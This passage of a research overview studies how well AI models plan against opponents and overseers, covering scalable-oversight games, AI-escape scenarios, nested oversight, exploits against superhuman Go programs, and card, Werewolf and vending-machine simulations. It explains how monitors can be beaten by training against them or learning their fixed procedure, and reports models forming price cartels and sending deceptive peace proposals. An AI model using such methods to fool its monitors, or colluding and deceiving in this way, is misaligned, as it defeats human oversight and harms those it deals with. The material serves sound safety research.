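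The game of hidden faults in code gave the most worrying slopes. Reviewers started well ahead, and even the strongest evaders barely won half their games against the weakest reviewers. But evaders improved faster, and would eventually overtake reviewers if both trends continued. Stronger evaders won more because they were better at producing faults that worked. Their working faults were no more likely to escape the reviewer than those of weaker models.

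The evader's slope in this game therefore mostly reflects programming skill and shouldn't be read as evidence that these models were getting better at adversarial planning. The slope still matters to an overseer, who faces more working faults whatever the reason. Engels and colleagues note that the faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

In the **AI escape** game, a monitor and an AI system trying to escape (the evader) each submitted plans for five rounds. A narrator, played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided what happened and whether the AI had escaped. The researchers ran 50 games for each pair of models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku because it often refused to play. Better monitors won more often, but evaders' win rates hardly improved with their ability. A forum post summarising the study, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes the evaders'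 ratings as rising slowly, but the paper calls them mostly constant.

The flat line for evaders is hard to interpret. The models may all have had similar strategic ability, and an analysis of the transcripts did find that they used similar strategies. Alternatively, the narrator may have failed to distinguish better plans from worse ones. When left to invent the story, it included the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of the games. The researchers tried changing the rules, for instance by telling the narrator to be strict, to see whether stronger evaders would win more often, but this made little difference. They also caution that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

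In all four games, the evaders were ordinary models following instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train them for the role but couldn't, because many were proprietary. GPT-Red's success as an attacker suggests that such training could matter a great deal.

They advise designers of oversight to look for games in which overseers start ahead and gain more from extra ability than evaders do. Of these four games, debate and AI escape come closest to meeting the second condition, although the reasons for the evaders' flat ratings are not equally convincing.

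### Nested oversight

Developers may one day need to check a model far more capable than any overseer they trust. Nested oversight is a proposal to do this in stages. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the developer treats the stronger model as trusted and has it check a still stronger one, and so on up to the target model. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

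Suppose both slopes are 1, so each extra point of general ability adds one point to the rating in either role. The target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but its rating as an evader equals the first overseer's rating as an overseer, and we can set both to 0. If the first overseer checks the target directly, it succeeds 50% of the time.

In the two-step case, the overseer first checks an intermediate model that is 200 points above it in general ability and 200 points below the target. The intermediate model's rating as an evader is therefore −200, and the overseer succeeds 76% of the time. The intermediate model then oversees the target. Its rating as an overseer is 200, because it is 200 points more capable than the first overseer, and the target's rating as an evader is 0, so the chance of success is again 76%. The chance that both checks succeed is 0.76 × 0.76,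 or about 58%.

Three steps make each check easier still, at 82%, but the overall chance falls to 56% because three checks have to succeed.

If the target is 400 points better at evading than the first overseer is at overseeing, a direct check succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, the first overseer checks an intermediate model rated 200 points above it, and the intermediate model then checks the target at the same disadvantage. Each check succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

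| Number of steps | Success if the target equals the first overseer at the game | Success if the target is 400 points better at the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 10 | 31% | 0.03% |

The extra step helps in the middle column and hurts in the right-hand column because the overseer's chance of beating an evader of equal general ability differs between them. In the middle column, the overseer would win 91% of the time, and shorter steps preserve more of that advantage. In the right-hand column, it would win only half the time, so every step up puts it at a disadvantage, and a longer chain adds more steps at which oversight can fail.

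When both slopes are 1, the chance of success with *n* steps is

(1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))^(−*n*),

where *G* is the target's lead in general ability and *D* is its lead in the game. For a general gap of 400, this formula implies that two steps beat one only if the game favours the overseer by at least 174 points between models of equal general ability. If the game favours overseers overwhelmingly, longer chains are best, with about nine steps for a gap of 1,500.

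Counterintuitively, the formula also implies that nested oversight gets easier if *G* grows while *D* stays the same. The target then needs more general ability to play the game as well as before, so evaders nearer the overseer's level must be worse at it.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Engels and colleagues point out that in practice one check may affect the next, which could make errors compound or shrink. Models from the same developer might also miss the same problems.

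An overseer wins these games by spotting a fault or preventing an escape, but winning doesn't make the model it beat trustworthy. Nested oversight needs each check to produce a model that will honestly oversee the next one, and none of the four games tests whether a check does this.

### Estimates for a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each. For a target 400 Arena points above the first overseer, they estimated these chances of success:

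- 51.7% for debate
- 13.5% for Mafia
- 10.0% for hidden faults in code
- 9.4% for AI escape.

Debate's result is the least impressive of the four when compared with guessing, although its figure looks far better than the others. A judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while an overseer who plays at random almost never wins the other three games.

The estimates for a 400-point gap also go beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models were only 274 Arena points apart. The researchers assumed that the straight lines continue and that neither side reaches a ceiling. According to the forum summary, the chance of success falls almost to zero beyond about 1,000 points, although in debate it should level off near 50%.

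All 14 models date from April 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Newer models might follow the same trend lines, follow steeper ones or have reached a ceiling, and researchers would have to rerun the games with them to find out. Until then, the percentages are best read as an example of the method.

The method could eventually provide a failure rate, which engineers in other fields take for granted. Engels and colleagues note that US regulators want the chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. They hope that more realistic games could one day give a comparable estimate for losing control of a powerful AI system. The estimate would also have to account for repetition. If oversight has a 90% chance of succeeding on each occasion and a single failure is permanent, the chance of getting through seven occasions is only 48%.

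### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

All these calculations depend on ratings that predict results between particular players. Such ratings can't exist for three rock-paper-scissors players who always play rock, scissors and paper respectively. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, so no three numbers can put each player above the one they beat.

Suppose A beats B in 90% of their games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If each pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating, and the Elo formula predicts an even result for every game. But if A and B play ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the ratings that best fit the results put A about 290 points above B and 145 above C. These ratings predict that A will beat C about 70% of the time, but A wins only 10% of their games.

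*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that even with cycles like this, the system settles on exactly one set of ratings. Those ratings depend on which games the players played. Settled ratings are therefore no evidence that the players can really be ranked.

Cycles also occur in real games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found many among human players rated between 1,300 and 1,700. It suggests that these cycles could be why people get stuck at that level, since they have to learn to beat many different styles before they can advance.

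Elo's arithmetic can fail even without cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are transitive but not additive, meaning that the better player usually wins but the gaps don't add up as Elo assumes. An overseer could then rank models correctly and still get a badly wrong answer by adding up gaps, as nested oversight requires. The paper also proposes a way to use results to measure how far a game departs from a simple ranking. Some rating systems use this kind of analysis to give each player two scores, one for skill and one for consistency.

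*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier work that pictures many real games as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles. There are few cycles among beginners, many among middling players and very few among the best. Go looked like a good example until 2022. If oversight follows this pattern, ratings should become more reliable as models get stronger.

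### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When choosing a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply.

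The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although its training used less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It won by luring KataGo into a blunder that let it capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. The adversary otherwise plays very badly, and human amateurs can beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best professionals.

Elo ratings can't represent these results. To score 97% against KataGo, the adversary would have to be rated about 600 points above it, and the amateurs who beat the adversary would have to be rated higher still.

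Searching more positions per move helped KataGo only to a limited extent. The adversary still won 72% of the time when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts also learned the adversary's technique and used it, without help from a computer, to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo had practised Go against itself for years of computing time, and the blunder hardly ever came up in those games. Before the adversary appeared, KataGo's record would have seemed excellent evidence that it could plan against opposition, because Go is a purely adversarial game with fixed rules and KataGo had practised it so much.

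Wang and colleagues were probing exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than against perfect play. An Elo rating averages over the opponents a player has met, while exploitability depends on the opponent that would do best against that player, so a player can have an excellent rating and still be highly exploitable. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, so a successful adversary gives only a lower bound.

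### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program on examples of one known blunder to teach it to avoid that mistake. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two of their own.

KataGo's new training stopped the original adversary completely. The researchers then trained adversaries further against the improved versions. One beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions per move. Another found a different kind of blunder, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against an earlier version that searched less.

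For the next defence, the researchers ran an arms race over nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final version usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. But a new adversary that had never met the intermediate versions beat it 81% of the time, after using less than 5% as much computing as its target. When KataGo searched more deeply, at 4,096 positions per move, this new adversary won only 4% of games. The adversary from the last round of the arms race won 42% of games even at 65,536 positions.

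Finally, the researchers trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which are good at recognising local patterns, and one theory was that these networks can't keep track of a ring that spans the board. A retrained adversary beat the transformer program in 78% of games.

In comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer offered an explanation. Fights involving rings of stones take an enormous number of forms and are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little experience to learn them well. What it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them. Each adversary's training probably settles on one or two of the many remaining weaknesses.

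In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. It cut the attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' study, so the result concerns a known attack. Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, but an adversary that can train against the defence is harder to withstand.

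Even so, KataGo remains an unusually strong opponent. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, few people in the Go world had expected him to win even with that help.

### Practice against the overseer

The Go result implies that an overseer with a higher rating than the model can still lose to it, if the model has learned to beat that particular overseer. Engels and colleagues' evaders had not practiced against their overseers, so the overseers' ratings resemble KataGo's before anyone trained an adversary against it.

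The adversary gained its advantage by playing a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. A deployed model would usually have far fewer chances to practice against its overseer, particularly if its first detected failure led the company to shut it down. But some models get this kind of practice, as Kenton and colleagues' debaters did against their fixed judge. A publicly available model is a risky choice of overseer for the same reason, since anyone can download it and train against it.

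Overseers can make an attacker's practice against them less useful by changing. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that update while an attacker is still learning, which their experiments did not include. A company could similarly keep its monitor private and replace it from time to time, though Tseng and colleagues also found that attacks learned on one version of KataGo often worked on others.

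Developers who rate overseers can also check for these problems. Comparing the predicted and actual results for every pair of models would reveal many cycles without requiring more games. Training an evader against the overseer takes more work, but it tests the case that the average rating leaves out. If KataGo's developers had reported both its rating and its result against a trained adversary in 2022, they would have published a superhuman rating and a 3% score against a program that loses to amateurs.

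## Card games, hidden-role games and competitive simulations

For small card games, unlike Go, a computer can calculate how much a perfect opponent could win from a player. Researchers can therefore score a player either by its results against rivals, as chess ratings do, or by its distance from equilibrium play. By both measures, the best language models of 2026 are very good at small betting games, but their ability in games with open conversation is much less clear.

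### What a perfect opponent could win

Suppose Alice and Bob each put one chip in a pot. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and only she sees it. She may then bet two more chips. If she does, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by matching her bet. If he calls, or if she didn't bet, the card decides who takes the chips.

In equilibrium, Alice bets with every winning card and bluffs with half of her losing cards, while Bob calls half of her bets. This table shows Alice's average winnings, in chips per deal, when she uses this strategy and when she never bluffs.

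| Bob's play | Alice never bluffs | Alice bluffs with half her losing cards |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 1 | 0.5 |
| Calls half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always folds | 0 | 0.5 |

If Alice never bluffs, she would rank first among rivals who always call. But if Bob knew she never bluffs, he would fold every time and reduce her winnings to zero, half a chip less than equilibrium play guarantees her. This half-chip shortfall is her exploitability, and it won't show up in her results unless a rival happens to play the strategy that beats her.

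The middle row shows that the Alice who never bluffs does exactly as well as the perfect one against a Bob who plays the equilibrium strategy. This matters for interpreting tests of language models, because breaking even with an equilibrium player shows that Alice isn't making outright mistakes, but an opponent who studies her might still exploit her. Finding out whether one could requires calculating the best response to her whole strategy, including how often she bluffs.

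### Programs built for one game

Early successes came from programs that each played a single game. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, approximated equilibrium play in two-player poker and beat top professionals in 2017. In 2019 Pluribus played poker at a superhuman level against several opponents at once, although equilibrium play does not guarantee a fixed value in games with more than two players. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash mastered Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. The same year, Meta's CICERO combined a language model with a strategic planner and reached human level at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal.

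General-purpose language models were at first much weaker than specialised game programs. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 to early 2025 on planning problems, board games and negotiation. OpenAI's o1 drew only 70% of its noughts and crosses games against a perfect program, although a careful player can always draw. It never drew at chess or Connect Four.

Language models can also write game-playing programs instead of playing directly. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project in which language-model agents devise general game-playing algorithms, which were tested on more than 400 games. A test of unaided play may therefore understate what a model can do when it can write and run programs.

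### Freshly generated betting games

Shadarevian and colleagues designed GENSTRAT as a test that models couldn't pass from memory. It generates new two-player, zero-sum betting games on demand, because a language model may have read thousands of pages about poker, and models eventually reach the top score on any fixed set of games. GENSTRAT combines hidden hands, betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices and rules that apply only in certain situations, and then writes a rulebook. The researchers want to measure how well a model applies its general knowledge of bluffing to a game it hasn't seen.

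One of the games uses eight cards, from 10 to king in two suits. Each player gets three cards and puts three of their ten chips in the pot. Between betting rounds, players may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Whoever has more chips also gets a secret look. The highest total of card values wins, with three points added for a pair of jacks and three subtracted for each king.

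The researchers rejected games that ran too long or gave one seat too large an advantage under random play. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and they chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible. They then measured five aspects of complexity by simulating play with simple programs:

- state space, the number of distinct situations a player can face
- temporal contingency, how much the best action now depends on what happens later in the deal
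- opponent dependence, how much it depends on who the opponent is
- private information, how much a player gains by planning around its own hidden cards
- precision, how much a slightly wrong action costs.

Temporal contingency was measured by trying each available action with many different continuations. The measure counts only the variation in outcomes that arises because different continuations favour different actions. It excludes variation that arises because some actions are better on average, or because some continuations are lucky whatever the player does.

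### The ranking

Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. They played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so neither side benefited from better cards. The models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they were playing. A model's score is its average lead in chips, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. A model that takes three chips from its opponent leads by six, because the opponent has also lost three.

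| Model | Average lead per game | 95% interval | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | not compared |
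| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 joined in September and played only three to five opponents each, so their rankings are the least certain. The last column ranks the models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), whose ratings Engels and colleagues used to measure general ability. Fable 5.1 ranked first there but tied for fifth in the card games.

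The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 over the eight hardest, although part of the increase came from higher stakes. Temporal contingency contributed most to the wider gap. The weakest models made elementary mistakes, such as calling a bet with a poor hand, while the strongest differed from one another mainly in how well they planned through the rest of the deal.

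Longer thinking may also help. In four model families, a high-effort version won more chips than a low-effort one against the same opponents on the same deals. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it came from just three games.

### Play against the equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues worked out equilibrium play for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

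For each of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of these games, the researchers then calculated how many chips the model had given up compared with the best available action, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra gave up no chips in 99.1% of its decisions.

As Alice's example shows, those decisions could not be improved against an equilibrium opponent, but a different opponent might still exploit them. To test for one source of weakness, the researchers gave models the same prompt ten times at points where equilibrium play requires a random choice. No model mixed its choices as equilibrium play does, much as Foster found in the matching game. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points.

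In these games, a perfect opponent could use this failure to win only about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average from the top group and 0.13 from the weakest models. The calculation assumes that the models play perfectly at every other point, so it doesn't measure their full exploitability.

The near-perfect scores also come mostly from the easier games. The researchers could score decisions in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, because the others were too large to solve. Matches were also short, and GPT-6 Astra made fewer than three decisions in a typical one. A player with an independent 0.9% chance of error at each decision would make three decisions without an error 97% of the time, but 100 decisions without an error only 40% of the time. A model working against an overseer for months might face far more than 100 decisions, although not every error would get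 it caught.

### Knowing the opponent's strategy

An overseer usually has weaknesses, so a model working against one would gain more from finding the best response to it than from playing the equilibrium strategy. To study this, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete programs to play 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, sometimes with the opposing program's strategy in their instructions and sometimes without.

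Disclosing the program's strategy was worth 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. For five solved games, the researchers scored each model's play from 0, the worst possible response to the program, to 1, the best. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the strategy and 1.02 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.71 to 1.01. Scores slightly above 1 reflect luck in the sampled deals. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way.

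In small games, strong models can already exploit a fixed strategy almost perfectly once someone explains it to them. An overseer who follows a fixed procedure therefore has good reason to keep its details private, though a properly randomised inspection schedule doesn't need this secrecy.

Without disclosure, reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results. A language model graded the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. In games with high temporal contingency, each extra grade for planning ahead was worth 0.93 chips more than in other games. The corresponding figure for reasoning about hidden cards was 1.15 chips, but reasoning about the opponent showed no such gain. These are correlations, and a model may write more about its cards when they are decisive.

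A betting game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, shows how good reasoning about an opponent can go wrong. Everyone knows who holds the queen. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that it should always bet with the king and bluff with the jack 9 times in 13. But Llama 3.3 70B called every time it held the queen, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed, and a player who knew Llama's habit would never have bluffed.

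GPT-6 Astra couldn't learn that habit because it didn't know its opponent and each match lasted one deal. The result is weak evidence about a model that faces the same monitor every day and can see which actions it flags. Shadarevian and colleagues also think that single deals leave too little room for adapting to an opponent, and suggest studying adaptation in richer settings.

### One ranking or several

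A score from betting games would be of little use to an overseer if it predicted only success at betting, so Shadarevian and colleagues tested the models on new games. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Predictions made in advance for ten new betting games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. For ten card games without betting, the results had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original ranking.

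Six other games included a board game with hidden territory, a market and a contract negotiation in which players could talk. Results from the individual games correlated with the original ranking at 0.66 to 0.88, and the combined results correlated at 0.95. The betting ranking also predicted these results better than LMArena's ranking. This is good evidence for a general strategic skill that a measure of overall ability only partly captures.

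A larger study found less agreement between games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models from early 2026 at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. GPT-5.2 came first at poker, beating every opponent, but fourth at chess.

Luck is unlikely to explain the poker result, since each pair of models played 20,000 hands and replayed every set of cards with the seats swapped. Gemini 3 Pro played too cautiously. When its opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, it folded 43.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2. Even GPT-5 mini, which finished last by a wide margin, won 65% of its poker matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

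The two studies are easier to reconcile if a general ranking can separate strong models from weak ones but can't reliably order models of similar strength. GENSTRAT's models ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, and such a wide spread in ability makes high correlations more likely. Even within GENSTRAT, Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games. An overseer comparing two models of similar strength would need a test that closely resembles the actual task.

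### Werewolves and trusted monitors

Hidden-role games seem to resemble oversight more closely than poker does, because some players have to conceal their aims while others try to detect them. In 2026 one safety researcher proposed using such games to check whether a model is weak enough to serve as a trusted monitor. As models improve, the case for trusting them may come to depend on a few skills that lag behind the rest. The researcher expected one of these to be flexible strategy against an adversary under uncertainty. To deceive its developers, a model would have to judge, for example, whether it was in a staged test and whether other models would cooperate with it.

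The researcher first considered Mafia, the game that Engels and colleagues used for their ratings, but suspected that it leaves little room for skill. Killers can avoid being identified by what they say if they copy innocent players exactly, and villagers can avoid being misled if they ignore the discussion and vote at random. Special roles complicate this, but they may only add a small guessing game.

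In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, more players have information and a reason to lie. In the experiment, five models received five of eight role cards, two of which were werewolves. During the night, some players looked at cards or swapped them, so a player could change sides without knowing it. After five rounds of group chat, everyone voted on whom to eliminate, and the village won if it eliminated a werewolf.

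GPT-5 mini played very badly in the game the researcher describes in detail. One player announced that she was now a werewolf. Another revealed that she was on the werewolves' side and named two of them. The group still voted out an innocent player. Gemini 3 Flash was much better at spotting contradictions, so it became the standard opponent.

The researcher then let stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, play the werewolves, but they did no better than Gemini 3 Flash. In a table of 133 results, the werewolves won 54 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55 with each of the other two models. The researcher concluded that frontier models could make superficially reasonable remarks but couldn't beat "random non stupid play".

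### Why the werewolves did no better

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best players of GENSTRAT's card games, so the Werewolf experiment's use of older models can't fully explain the contrast. More likely, the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference. Allowing for chance, its 133 results are compatible with either of the stronger models having an advantage or a disadvantage of about nine percentage points. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) likewise calls the final win rate in Werewolf a high-variance signal, and also examines players' behaviour during the game.

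Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had far more data, from 31,472 eight-player games of Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro had an Elo rating of 151 and Gemini 3 Flash 124. A gap of 27 points corresponds to winning about 54% of the time, and distinguishing that reliably from 50% would take more than a thousand games. Random samples of 1,000 games from their data contained about two cycles each, but the full set contained none.

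The ranking also shows that Gemini 3 Flash was a strong baseline. It came second of eight models, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a model that does no better than Gemini 3 Flash isn't necessarily playing badly compared with other models. The ratings don't measure how well any of them would play against people.

Open conversation could also be harder for models than fixed rules, but Werewolf, which consists largely of talk, still produced a clear ranking of them. Performance in GENSTRAT's negotiation game, which also allows talk, had a correlation of 0.82 with performance in the betting games. But that game has only two players, and persuading a group may require other skills.

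*SocialGym* (2026) examined 2,082 votes in another version of Werewolf. When GPT-5 mini was on the village side, 77% of its votes named a living werewolf, compared with 39% for random voting. Part of this advantage comes from the Seer, a role that can learn other players' identities. Even so, the result is surprising given how badly the model did in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, and it is a reason not to declare a model safe on the basis of one game in which it played badly.

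The rules of a game can matter more than the difference between two good models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that villagers won 73.4% of games under the usual rules, with Gemini 3 Pro in every seat. The Seer could announce its identity and rely on the Doctor, who can save one player a night, to protect it every time. Four rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row, reduced the villagers' win rate to 56.7% with the same model. Improving the oversight procedure might therefore help an overseer as much as using a better model.

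None of these hidden-role comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and newer models may be better at these games. Developers can also train models on such games directly, because the rules determine who wins. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses wins and losses in three hidden-role games to train models, then tests them on three others. It uses hidden-role games because they separate models best on SocialGym's leaderboard, which suggests that skill does make a difference.

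*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains models on games including One Night Werewolf, and separates reading other players from influencing their votes. That distinction would help in choosing a trusted monitor, which needs to read others well but would be more dangerous if it could also sway them. A developer who trusts a model because it plays these games badly would also need to know that nobody has trained it on the games since the test.

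### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines conversation and planning. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Promises are not binding, so a player has to judge which allies will keep their word and when to betray them.

Yao and colleagues included the game in their benchmark and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the negotiations on six measures, such as how often other players accepted a model's proposals, whether the deals benefited both sides and whether the model considered other players' perspectives. They compared Claude's judgements with human ones. They concluded that most models of the time cooperated and negotiated poorly. They also found that interacting with many players could make o1's reasoning less coherent.

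These scores describe a model's negotiating style more than its ability to plan against others. A player can make generous proposals and still fail to see a betrayal coming. Winning isn't a clean measure of planning ability either, because a strong player may lose when three neighbours attack it together.

The safety researcher who chose One Night Ultimate Werewolf had first considered Diplomacy but found it too dependent on searching through possible moves. Another team ran Diplomacy games between models and reported large differences in how often the models betrayed allies. The software that presented the game also changed the models' behaviour dramatically, and in different ways for each model. A Diplomacy score may therefore depend a good deal on who ran the test and how.

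### Rival vending machines

In market simulations, models compete at something closer to ordinary work. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible by finding suppliers, negotiating prices and keeping the machine stocked. Some of the suppliers are frauds. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

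Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and sent roughly thirty times more cash to fraudulent suppliers. In one run, it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

A possible explanation is that Anthropic had dropped part of the training used for Opus 4.7. *Your AI Will Cheat on Its Own Test* (Stratta, 2026) quotes the company's system card, its published account of the model's tests, which describes this training as focused on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic removed it because it had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior".

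Stratta also writes that Opus 4.8 got scammed thirty times more often. However, Andon Labs measured the money lost rather than the number of scams, and a few very large payments could account for much of the difference. Memory problems may have contributed too. At its maximum effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often and probably forgot more. It did much better at a lower setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7. Isolating the effect of the missing training would require comparing versions of the same model with and without it.

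Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a similar weakness outside the simulation. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, but it was somewhat less robust in several settings where models act on their own, including against instructions planted in the material they read. Anthropic's safeguards closed this gap in practice. Without them, a developer who chose Opus 4.8 as a monitor because of its higher general scores might have got one that was easier to fool.

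Later Claude models were tougher competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. When it competed in the Arena against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, neither rival proposed fixing prices, but Fable 5 did. Claude Opus 5 then set a record in the version without rivals, with an average final balance of $11,182.

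According to Stratta, Opus 5 formed a price cartel in each of six Arena runs against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. It broke eleven price truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. In one clear case of adversarial planning, it sent a competitor a peace proposal while its private reasoning showed that it planned to keep undercutting.

But GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Opus 5 for first place while behaving much better. It approved about 71% of customers' refund requests, while Opus 5 approved roughly 10%. Breaking agreements therefore doesn't measure how well a model can plan against others. Profit doesn't measure this cleanly either, since a model can also earn more by keeping its machine full. The market game in GENSTRAT leaves out most of the shopkeeping. Models compete over products and production capacity without knowing which round will be the last, and they swap positions after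 each match. GPT-6 Astra won by a wide margin, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly tied for second.

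## Wargames

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines wargames as simulations of conflicts in which participants' decisions influence future events. Many wargames let players attempt anything they can describe. This makes them closer than cards or chess to the situation of a model working against its overseer, which would not be limited to the moves in a rulebook. But someone has to decide what each move achieves, so a player's result also reflects that person's judgement. Studies of language models in wargames have so far shown much more about how readily the models escalate a conflict than about how well they plan.

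### How a wargame works

Suppose two teams play the governments of Red and Blue, which both claim an island. Each team sits in its own room and knows only its own forces. On the first turn, Blue orders its marines to land on the northern beach, while Red orders its submarines to lay mines there. An adjudicator, or umpire, reads both orders, decides that the mines sink one ship, and tells each team only what its commanders would know. The teams then plan the next turn.

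*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes how wargame umpires decide outcomes. In the 1820s, players of Kriegsspiel, an early wargame, settled each clash with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow. Wargamers still use both methods and call them rigid and free adjudication. Under a semi-rigid method, the rules produce a result that the lead umpire may overrule. The US Army War College has had mixed results with rigid games in its teaching. Its online journal, War Room (2026), reports that a few seminars have since tried a simpler exercise in which language models speed up the adjudication.

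Professionals usually care less about which team gets the island than about how the teams played. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, writes that good designers treat a wargame as an expensive, one-time research project whose outcome may matter less than the events leading up to it. If Blue's marines spend two turns waiting for fuel, the navy learns about a supply problem even if Blue wins. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein cites, thinks the reasoning behind the players' decisions is more worth recording than the decisions themselves.

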